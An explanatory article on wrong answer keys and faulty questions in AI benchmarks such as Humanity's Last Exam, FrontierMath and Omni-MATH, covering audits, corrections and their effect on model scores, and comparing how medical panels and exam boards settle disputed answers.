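The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran the project. They wanted a harder successor to MMLU, on which leading models already scored above 90%. Their article in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), credits nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The public test has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are in mathematics. One ecology question is about how many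 paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Few reviewers could answer it without finding the right anatomical study.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Contributors filled in a form with the question, the answer key, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their own name and institution. The key was either a short exact answer or one of at least five options. The form then submitted the question to several AI models.

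| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | over 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of review | 6,000 |
| Public questions | 2,500 |

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. An exact-answer question qualified only if all of them missed it. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The models scored above zero on the finished test because their answers vary between runs. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8%. The organisers warn that small differences near zero mean little.

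People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers graded each question against a rubric and sent comments, mainly to help the contributor improve it. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers chose from the questions with good grades.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), the project's preprint, includes the reviewers' instructions. These called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take "more than 5 minutes". The Nature article mentions no time limit and says that reviewers were "not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the rationales. A reviewer may be able to see within five minutes that a question is vague or has two answers, but can rarely check a long proof or find the study behind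 a claim about hummingbird tendons in that time.

The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, the prize money would have paid for two specialists to spend an hour each on every public question.

The prizes also gave contributors little reason to worry about a wrong key. In *QuALITY*, writers lost their bonus if most validators disagreed with the key. In HLE, a wrong key made it easier to meet the requirement that models fail the question, and it hurt the contributor's chance of a prize only if a reviewer noticed it.

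### What the filter does to wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 10% have wrong answer keys. The models' answers match the key on 80% of the sound questions but only 5% of the wrongly keyed ones. The filter rejects every question on which the models' answers match the key.

| | Submitted | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Wrong key | 100 | 5 | 95 |
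| **Total** | 1,000 | 725 | 275 |

Of the 275 accepted questions, 95 (about 35%) have wrong answer keys. The filter removed most of the sound questions but hardly any of those with wrong keys.

In general, let *r* be the share of submissions with a wrong key, *s* the chance that the models give the key on a sound question, and *t* the chance that they give it on a wrongly keyed one. Then:

**wrong share among accepted questions = r(1 − t) / (r(1 − t) + (1 − r)(1 − s))**

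Changing one rate at a time shows which assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Wrong keys among accepted questions |
|---|---|
| Rates as above | 35% |
| Models give the key on 50% of sound questions | 17% |
| Models give the key on 95% of sound questions | 68% |
| Only 2% of submissions have wrong keys | 9% |
| Models give the key on 20% of wrongly keyed questions | 31% |

The result depends mainly on how many wrong answer keys people submit and how many of the sound questions the models can answer. How often the models match a wrong key makes little difference.

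*s* could be 80% even if none of the six models was very good, because a right answer from any one of them was enough to reject an exact-answer question. If each model could answer 24% of the sound questions, and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.76⁶ = 81% of them. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, so each would need to answer somewhat more than 24%.

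The models failed about 19% of the 70,000 attempted questions for HLE, and these 13,000 questions went to reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models failed 95% of those, they would account for 3,325 of the questions sent to reviewers, or 26%. This estimate is rough because many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. Contributors could keep editing a question until the models failed it, which could happen because an edit made the question harder or because it made the question ambiguous.

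Reviewers can filter out wrongly keyed questions, but to cut the share of wrong keys from 35% to 5%, they would have to accept sound questions ten times as often as wrongly keyed ones. Reviewers who don't have to check the rationale are unlikely to be that selective.

### Student audits and a bug bounty

The organisers knew that review had left errors. Before release, they had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions (300, according to the preprint). When a student reported an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. Common problems included open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding, and questions from contributors whose other questions were rarely accepted. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, then repeated the audit on a new sample.

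They used these audits to estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. With 200 questions, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The students may also have missed errors in fields they didn't know well, or accepted a wrong answer key because the question's author defended it.

After release, the organisers opened a bug bounty where anyone could report a wrong answer key or a faulty question. They checked each report themselves and consulted the question's author when they thought it useful. Public reporting brings in specialists whom the organisers would not have found. However, it covers only the questions that somebody reads closely, so a question with no reports may still be faulty.

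The organisers also removed questions that were too easy to look up. They inspected each question that a model answered correctly only with web search. This has a side effect similar to the difficulty filter's, because it is likely to remove questions whose answer key agrees with an easily found source but keeps those whose key contradicts it. The effect was probably small, since the models' scores hardly changed after the removals.

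A separate set of private questions helps the organisers detect models that have memorised the public ones. The public can't report errors in the private questions, so the organisers have to find them themselves. They have announced a version of the public set called HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

### FutureHouse checks the answers against the literature

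FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, tested its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and noticed answer keys that looked wrong. One of its earlier agents, PaperQA2, searches scientific papers and can look for contradictions between them (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024). FutureHouse audited text-only questions with its own research tools and experts in both fields, who examined the keys and rationales.

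In July 2025 it reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of these questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed both human and AI checks (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

FutureHouse's margin of error of 3.7 points is surprisingly narrow. A simple random sample would need about 580 questions for a 95% margin that small, but HLE has only about 450 questions in chemistry, biology and medicine, including those with images. Either FutureHouse checked more than half of the eligible questions and allowed for that in its calculation, or the 3.7 points are one standard error, which would make the 95% margin about 7 points.

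One of the disputed questions asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, and the rationale cites a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard and found that the one-hour limit applies to vials, while staff must use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects that the error came from a misleading slide in a presentation on a California government website. AI research tools find the same slide and often repeat its answer, so a model can get credit by relying on a misleading source.

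The other case is less clear. A multiple-choice question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating:

- Three of the single options are plants or insects with New Zealand names. No snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand, so the rationale rules these out.
- The remaining single options are nectar and fungus. The key is nectar, and the rationale says that several papers have recorded it.
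- Two further options combine others on the list, and both include a New Zealand species.

FutureHouse could not find those papers. It found records of related insects eating nectar, and a study of stomach contents that found aphids and sometimes pollen, but no nectar. This makes the answer key doubtful, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a standard that contradicts the key. One old observation in a paper that nobody has digitised would be enough to make the key right.

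FutureHouse believes the incentive to write questions that models fail led to trick questions. One asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but models gave another answer. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, expect it to be a solid, and do not all agree that it is a noble gas.

The audit can't show how much of the 29% is due to the difficulty filter, because FutureHouse examined only questions that had passed it. The organisers could find out by checking a random sample of the roughly 57,000 attempts that the filter rejected. If a much smaller share of those had wrong answer keys, the filter would account for most of the 29%.

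### The organisers' reply

The organisers responded with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts examined each question, and its author could answer their objections. The experts still disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty, the figure would have been 25%.

| Check | Questions | What counts as a fault | Rate |
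|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' audit | Sample from all subjects | Disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers' review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after discussion | 18% |
| The same review | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published literature | 29% |

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. The organisers say that in several cases one reviewer confirmed the answer key by knowing a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. By their count, discussion cleared 7 of every 25 disputed questions. If those decisions were right, a single expert's objection is correct 72% of the time, which is enough to flag a question but not to settle whether it is faulty.

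Discussion can also get faulty questions approved, because the author knows the question best and has a reason to defend it. One of GPQA's physics reviewers, for example, apologised for a "careless mistake" even though the question's wording was wrong. A fair procedure would let authors supply evidence but leave the decision to people with no stake in it.

The standards of evidence differ too. Some HLE questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, because the organisers wanted to test knowledge that isn't on the internet. A reviewer who relies on published papers can't confirm the answers to these questions and may find papers that seem to contradict them. This is a reasonable defence of an individual question, but a benchmark shouldn't rest on answers that only the contributor can confirm, because nobody else can tell a rare insight from a mistake. The form could have asked for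 the unpublished data behind these questions.

The organisers add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible listed option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that was right without the list. The snakefly question may be sound by the organisers' standard, since nectar is arguably the best option left. But the wording should make clear when a question asks for the best available option rather than an established fact.

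The organisers' figures are also high. The organisers compare their 15.4% rate with those of other well-known benchmarks and point out that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. That disagreement may explain the high rate, but it doesn't make the score more meaningful, because a mismatch with the answer key is weak evidence about a model when experts can't agree on the answer.

### HLE-Verified: repairing the questions

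In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, including members of its Qwen model team, released a version of the exam with all 2,500 questions checked and some rewritten.

The work had two stages. In the first, they looked for questions that needed no change:

1. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the rationale separately and wrote short notes.
2. Several AI models tried the question eight times, and a comparison with the key showed where models and key strongly disagreed.
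3. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence and passed the question only if both problem and answer seemed right.

In the second stage, they tried to repair the rest without changing what each question was meant to test:

1. Two outside teams separately proposed corrections, first to the problem, then to the solution, then to the answer.
2. AI models suggested further repairs and tested the proposals.
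3. Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals, or set the question aside if it remained doubtful.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and they also repaired questions whose only fault was in the rationale, so their results don't show that 73% of HLE is faulty. Each uncertain question is labelled with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

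Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors judged 37% of the keys in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. If biology and medicine questions passed the first stage at the same rate as the whole test, about 28% of all questions in those fields would have wrong keys, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The auditors left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the keys in physics, engineering and the humanities undecided, so a low count of wrong keys in physics doesn't show that its keys are good.

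Some of the errors were obvious. The answer key for a medical question gave the wrong part of the brain as the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key for a geometry question was a general formula that failed when the auditors worked out small cases. HLE's reviewers could often have done this kind of check within five minutes.

Other repairs are open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next word, and a "target" model accepts it with this probability:

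**acceptance probability = min(1, target's probability for the word / draft's probability for the word)**

The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so in theory the rate is exactly 1. The original answer was less than 1, because a computer chip runs the calculation differently in the two roles and rounding makes the results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1, which is right for the algorithm, but the contributor may have been asking what an engineer would see in practice. If so, it would have been better to reword the question to specify theory or practice.

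### What the repairs did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues then tested several models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The columns for faulty questions cover those whose problem or answer key the team had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
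| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

They summarise the gains as 7 to 10 percentage points across the whole test and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions, though DeepSeek gained 11.5 points overall. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of its competitors, so there is no sign that the company's repairs favoured its own model.

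These gains also show how many questions had a fault that changed scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the faulty questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones must make up about 9.95/38.04 = 26% of the text-only test, or about 560 questions. The gains of most other models give nearly the same figure. The share would rise above half if all the uncertain questions were faulty too.

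That 26% includes problems with wording or notation as well as wrong keys. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in the problem statements were in notation or formatting. Some of these would have confused a model, but others probably made no difference to its answer.

After the repairs, every model did at least as well on the formerly faulty questions as on the whole test, and most did much better. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, compared with 29% overall. One possible explanation is that fairly easy questions had passed the difficulty filter because their keys were wrong. Another is that the auditors used AI models to suggest and test repairs, which may have drawn some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. According to the paper, experts made the final decisions, but its appendix also contains a prompt that tells a model to act as "final adjudicator" between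 proposed repairs. To distinguish between the two explanations, specialists who have not seen any model's answer would have to solve a random sample of the repaired questions.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence could help to find faulty questions. When they repaired faulty problem statements, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Low confidence may therefore point to a confusing question, although it may only mean that the question is hard. It can't reveal a wrong key, because the model isn't given the key. To find wrong keys, an organiser should look for questions on which models are very confident of an answer that differs from the key.

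Wrong keys also affect one of HLE's best-known findings, that models give wrong answers with great confidence. The organisers measured this by comparing each model's stated confidence with how often its answers matched the key. A model that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the faulty questions, the repairs cut GPT-5.2's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 63 to 28 points. Over the whole test, its error fell only from 45 to 36, and the other models' errors were still between 32 and 63. The faulty questions therefore exaggerated the models' overconfidence, but most of it remained after the repairs.

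## FrontierMath and Omni-MATH: checking hard mathematics problems

Expert mathematicians reviewed FrontierMath's problems, which have exact answers. They had to check long solutions, which reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to do. Even so, an audit later corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. It also had to be "guessproof", with at most a 1% chance of finding the answer without doing the mathematics. A model submits a short Python program that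 produces its answer, and a script compares the result with the answer key.

Other mathematicians then checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. Epoch also offered bounties for finding errors. The benchmark grew to 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 contain 300 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 50 research-level problems.

### From 5% to 42%

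Epoch's figures for the share of faulty problems changed greatly over 19 months:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | about a third |
| June 2026 | Corrected or removed after the audit | 42% |

The October 2025 figure comes from *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), in which Epoch AI gives the original estimate as 7% and assumes 10% to be cautious. The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in which Epoch called the errors "fatal" and said it believed most of the flags were valid. A thorough human review was still to come.

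Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the final changes, which affected 147 of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 123 of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed the other 5. In Tier 4, which holds the research-level problems, it corrected 12 of the 19 faulty problems and removed the other 7. This left 338 problems in total. The Tier 4 problems were no more likely to be faulty (38%, against 43% in Tiers 1–3), but they seem to have been harder to repair.

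The difference between 5% and 42% is too large to be explained by chance in the 2024 sample. If 42% of problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 draws. The benchmark had only about 180 problems in November 2024, and those may have been better than the ones added later. If they weren't, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate only if the reviewers can recognise the errors.

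### What the corrections did to the scores

After the corrections, scores rose "across the board" but the models' ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, collects Tier 4 scores from before and after the update. GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to about 76%. Google's system stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from about 13 points to about 3.

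The corrections may not account for all of GPT-5.5's rise. Its score of 35% on the old Tier 4 meant it solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems and all twelve that Epoch corrected, then solved all twelve after correction, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. For the corrections alone to explain the rise, nearly every one would have had to turn a failure into a success, so differences between the two runs probably contributed too.

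The new scores also limit how many keys can still be wrong. A model will almost never match a wrong key by luck on a guessproof problem, so a score of 87% means that at most about 13% of the keys are wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the keys. That could happen here because an AI-assisted review helped decide which keys to change.

The faults had also distorted Epoch's view of what models could do. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. Epoch estimated that further attempts with the same models would not get past 70%, and considered most of the remaining problems too hard for them. The audit later found faults in 43% of Tiers 1–3, which leaves 57% sound. The solved problems need not be the same as the sound ones, but faulty problems probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

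One of Epoch's experiments could have given an early warning of errors in the answer key. A researcher drew ten problems that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. If GPT-5 kept arriving at the same answer to a problem, that would have been a good reason to check the key.

### Why did expert review miss so much?

Epoch has published little about the errors in FrontierMath. It called them "small but critical", and in 2025 it said they occur in answer keys, checking scripts and ambiguous problem statements. It didn't report how common each kind was in its announcements of the new version.

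Others have guessed at the missing details. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary, attributes the errors to lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and mistakes in turning correct solutions into checking code. It also says that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. These claims are plausible, but the commentary gives no source for them. Digital Applied reasonably infers from the higher scores that the old version had been marking right answers wrong. It also says that Epoch compared the 42% error rate with ImageNet's, but Epoch made that comparison in 2024, about the earlier estimate of 1 in 20.

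The format partly explains why answer keys contain errors. A reader can often repair a small slip in a written proof, but a slip in calculating a twelve-digit number makes the key wrong. If each solution has 50 steps and writers make an unnoticed mistake in 1% of steps, about 40% of the answers will be wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Answers that are hard to guess are also hard to check by eye, since a wrong twelve-digit number looks as believable as the right one.

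GPQA's specialists had to answer each question before they saw the answer key, but solving a FrontierMath problem independently can take days. Epoch's launch announcement says that reviewers verified correctness, but it doesn't say whether they solved the problems without seeing the answers.

Few outsiders could help, because nearly all the problems are private. OpenAI has access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and to the solutions of 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The public could see only a few samples, and even those got little scrutiny. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, says that the first sample problem made no sense as written. The problem had been online for four months and the fault took five minutes to spot, but apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was wrong,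 but added that models seemed to have interpreted it as intended.

Comparing FrontierMath's answer keys with models' answers, as later audits of MMLU did, would not have worked at first. No model solved more than 2% of the problems in November 2024, so a model's disagreement with the key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. By early 2026 the best models were solving up to half of Tiers 1–3, and their disagreements with the key had become worth reviewing.

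In October 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A breakdown of FrontierMath's own errors would be useful to others who review similar problems.

### Regrade the old answers or ask again?

Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, while it was testing GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the test). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that they needed different repairs:

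| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The grader | The problem statement |
| Are the models' old answers still usable? | Yes | No, because they answer a different question |
| Repair | Grade the saved answers again | Correct the statement and run the models again |
| Which models | All with saved answers | Those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4 |
| Models that gained credit | 5 | 2 |

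Terminal-Bench's version numbers mark the same distinction. A wrong answer key, like a faulty grader, needs only regrading. Epoch presumably left the weakest models out of the rerun to save money. Those models would probably have failed anyway, but the rule gives a second chance only to models that were already doing well, and each problem was worth about two percentage points on this 48-problem test.

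Epoch also corrected the statement of a public problem at that time. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author intended. Several models are very unlikely to agree on the same twelve-digit number by luck.

### Omni-MATH-2: when two graders disagree

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems that its makers copied from contest pages and a forum. Many answers are formulas that can be written in several equivalent forms, so a language model called Omni-Judge grades the responses. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked both the problems and the grader in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

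A mathematician read every problem twice. The resulting version, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%). Many of these only fixed the typesetting, so 14.6% is not an error rate. The team also did not systematically check the answer keys. It tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuited to grading against an exact answer, some for more than one reason:

| Tag | Problems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
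| Proof | 115 | The key says something like "proven", and the grader ignores the proof itself |
| Image | 61 | The original problem has a picture, which is usually missing |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest gives points for a close estimate, but the grader wants the exact number |
| Should delete | 25 | The entry is empty, a duplicate or otherwise unusable |

GPT-5's answer to one estimation problem would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rule, but the grader marked it wrong. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve them. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong, and a second grader, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong. The answer to one of the unusable entries is the smallest positive integer that appears nowhere in the problems of a particular contest. GPT-5 gave the right number without seeing the contest paper, which suggests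 it had memorised the answer.

Ballon and colleagues then had both graders mark five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini did the grading, but not when Omni-Judge did. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found a faulty problem or answer key in 14. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Yet the two graders gave GPT-5 nearly the same overall score. Omni-Judge must have accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected right ones, so a comparison of total scores would not have revealed these errors.

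The 96.4% applies only to the disagreements, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The mathematicians did not look at cases where the graders agreed, so the figure leaves out any answers that both graders misjudged.

Even people can find it hard to see that two answers are equivalent. In one problem, the answer key is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The two expressions agree for every n, but proving this took two mathematicians, with help from several AI models. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it contained a rounding symbol and the key did not.

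A better grader can't make up for a wrong answer key. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, including (2, 1). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 answered with a general rule that covers every such pair. The grader GPT-5 mini, following its instructions to treat the key as correct, marked the rule wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for bad reasons.

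Running two graders therefore shows where grading is unreliable and also helps find some wrong answer keys. Here, 14 of the 100 disagreements revealed a faulty problem or key that the earlier cleaning had missed.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a proof instead of an answer key

An organiser can avoid answer keys by asking for something that a program can check directly. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for objects such as graphs and has a separate checking program for each problem. These programs can also be faulty, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

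Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use one checker for everything. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step of a proof. A model must prove the conjecture or prove that it is false. A tool called Comparator then examines the submission:

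1. It confirms that the proof is of exactly the original statement, with the same definitions. Otherwise a model could redefine a term until the conjecture became trivial.
2. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This also catches `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is missing.
3. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

A solution can be graded without anyone knowing the answer in advance or reading the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first official run, and four other models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

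With this method, a model may find a correct proof and still fail the item because it can't formalize the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that most of this code formalized a known result that Lean's library lacked.

The remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't say what the mathematician meant. One conjecture in the benchmark says that for every whole number n above 2, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z with

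**4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z**

For n = 5, for example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If somebody states the problem in Lean but forgets to specify ordinary fractions, Lean will use whole-number division, which rounds down. For every n above 4, 4/n then becomes 0, and so does 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4. For n = 3 and n = 4, both sides equal 1 if x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3. A famous open problem would then have a proof of a few lines, and Comparator would rightly accept it.

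The original wording can also be ambiguous. In an earlier project, an AI system disproved one reading of Erdős problem 741 and proved another, while a third reading is still open.

Fifty of the 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, checked that they matched the originals. Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors, and it has been looking for more expert reviewers. These reviewers have much less to do than FrontierMath's original reviewers, because they have to understand a short statement rather than verify a solution that took days to find. Organisers can also have a model attempt each new statement on a small budget. If the model settles a conjecture that has been open for decades in a few lines, someone should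 check the statement for errors.

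## Settling a disputed answer: medical panels, exam boards and benchmark corrections

A program such as Lean can settle a dispute about a proof, but in most subjects people have to decide. They can vote, discuss the evidence or leave the decision to somebody senior. Doctors and exam boards have dealt with this problem for much longer than benchmark makers.

### Three specialists and a vote

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared voting and discussion as ways to settle disputed grades. They worked mainly at Google and were developing an AI model to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye. Doctors grade the condition as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage), and they often disagree. In earlier studies, agreement between graders, measured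 by kappa, ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in live meetings, until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion also graded the photographs.

The discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs (6%), 97 of them to a more severe grade. Of the 210 photographs graded moderate or worse after discussion, the majority vote had put 25 (12%) below moderate.

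The specialists had individually caught 75%, 74% and 82% of those 210 cases. If their misses had been independent, at least two of them would have caught the disease in 87% of the cases, and at least one in 99%. The majority vote actually caught 88%, so in most of the cases it missed, one specialist had probably seen the disease but been outvoted. In a discussion, that specialist can show the others where it is.

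The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 16% of the same cases. A retina specialist examined all 193 photographs on which that vote differed from the panel's final grade, and gave a likely reason for each:

| Likely reason | Photographs | Panel's grade higher | Panel's grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Disease, or a flaw in the image? | 39 | 6 | 33 |
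| Bleeding, or a microaneurysm? | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Bleeding, or not? | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the vote's errors came from graders overlooking small signs of disease or mistaking dust and lens marks for it. A mark on a lens appears in many photographs, so the same mistake recurred.

Krause and colleagues treated the panel's final grade as the truth, so the majority vote could not have scored higher than the panel. The panel also skipped photographs on which all three members had agreed, so it could not catch signs that all three had missed. But the study's AI model provides some independent support for the panel. Measured against the majority vote, the model's accuracy at detecting mild or worse disease hardly improved with sharper images. Measured against the panel's grades, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 1 is perfect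 and 0.5 is guessing. Sharper images should help most with tiny signs, and using the majority vote as the answer key hid that improvement.

Some disagreements arose because the specialists used different rules, not because they saw different things in the photographs. When checking for swelling near the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the standard rule allowed. The panel settled on the standard rule and reassessed the affected photographs. A vote would have left answers based on both rules in the answer key.

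### The rolling circle

On 1 May 1982, about 300,000 students took a version of the SAT, the US college admission test, that included a question about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B. Students had to work out how many revolutions A has made when its centre first returns to its starting point. The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the answer key listed 3 as correct.

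The right answer is 4. If A has radius *r*, then B has radius 3*r*, and A's centre travels around a circle of radius 4*r*. A rolling circle turns once each time its centre travels 2π*r*:

**revolutions = 2π(4*r*) / 2π*r* = 4**

The question's writers had divided the circumference of B by the circumference of A and got 3, which would be correct if A rolled the same distance along a straight line.

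Three high-school students in New York separately proved that the right answer to an SAT mathematics question was not among the options, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). The College Board, which sponsors the test, accepted the proof and explained the mistake. It rescored the mathematics section without the question and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. Most scores stayed the same, and others changed by up to 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800.

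A vote would have kept the wrong answer. According to Scientific American, the test's writers had not thought of 4 and did not offer it even as a wrong option. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, later studied the results of more than 100,000 test takers and concluded that the question was arguably ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the turns are measured against, but that almost nobody had noticed. A does turn three times when measured against the line joining the two centres.

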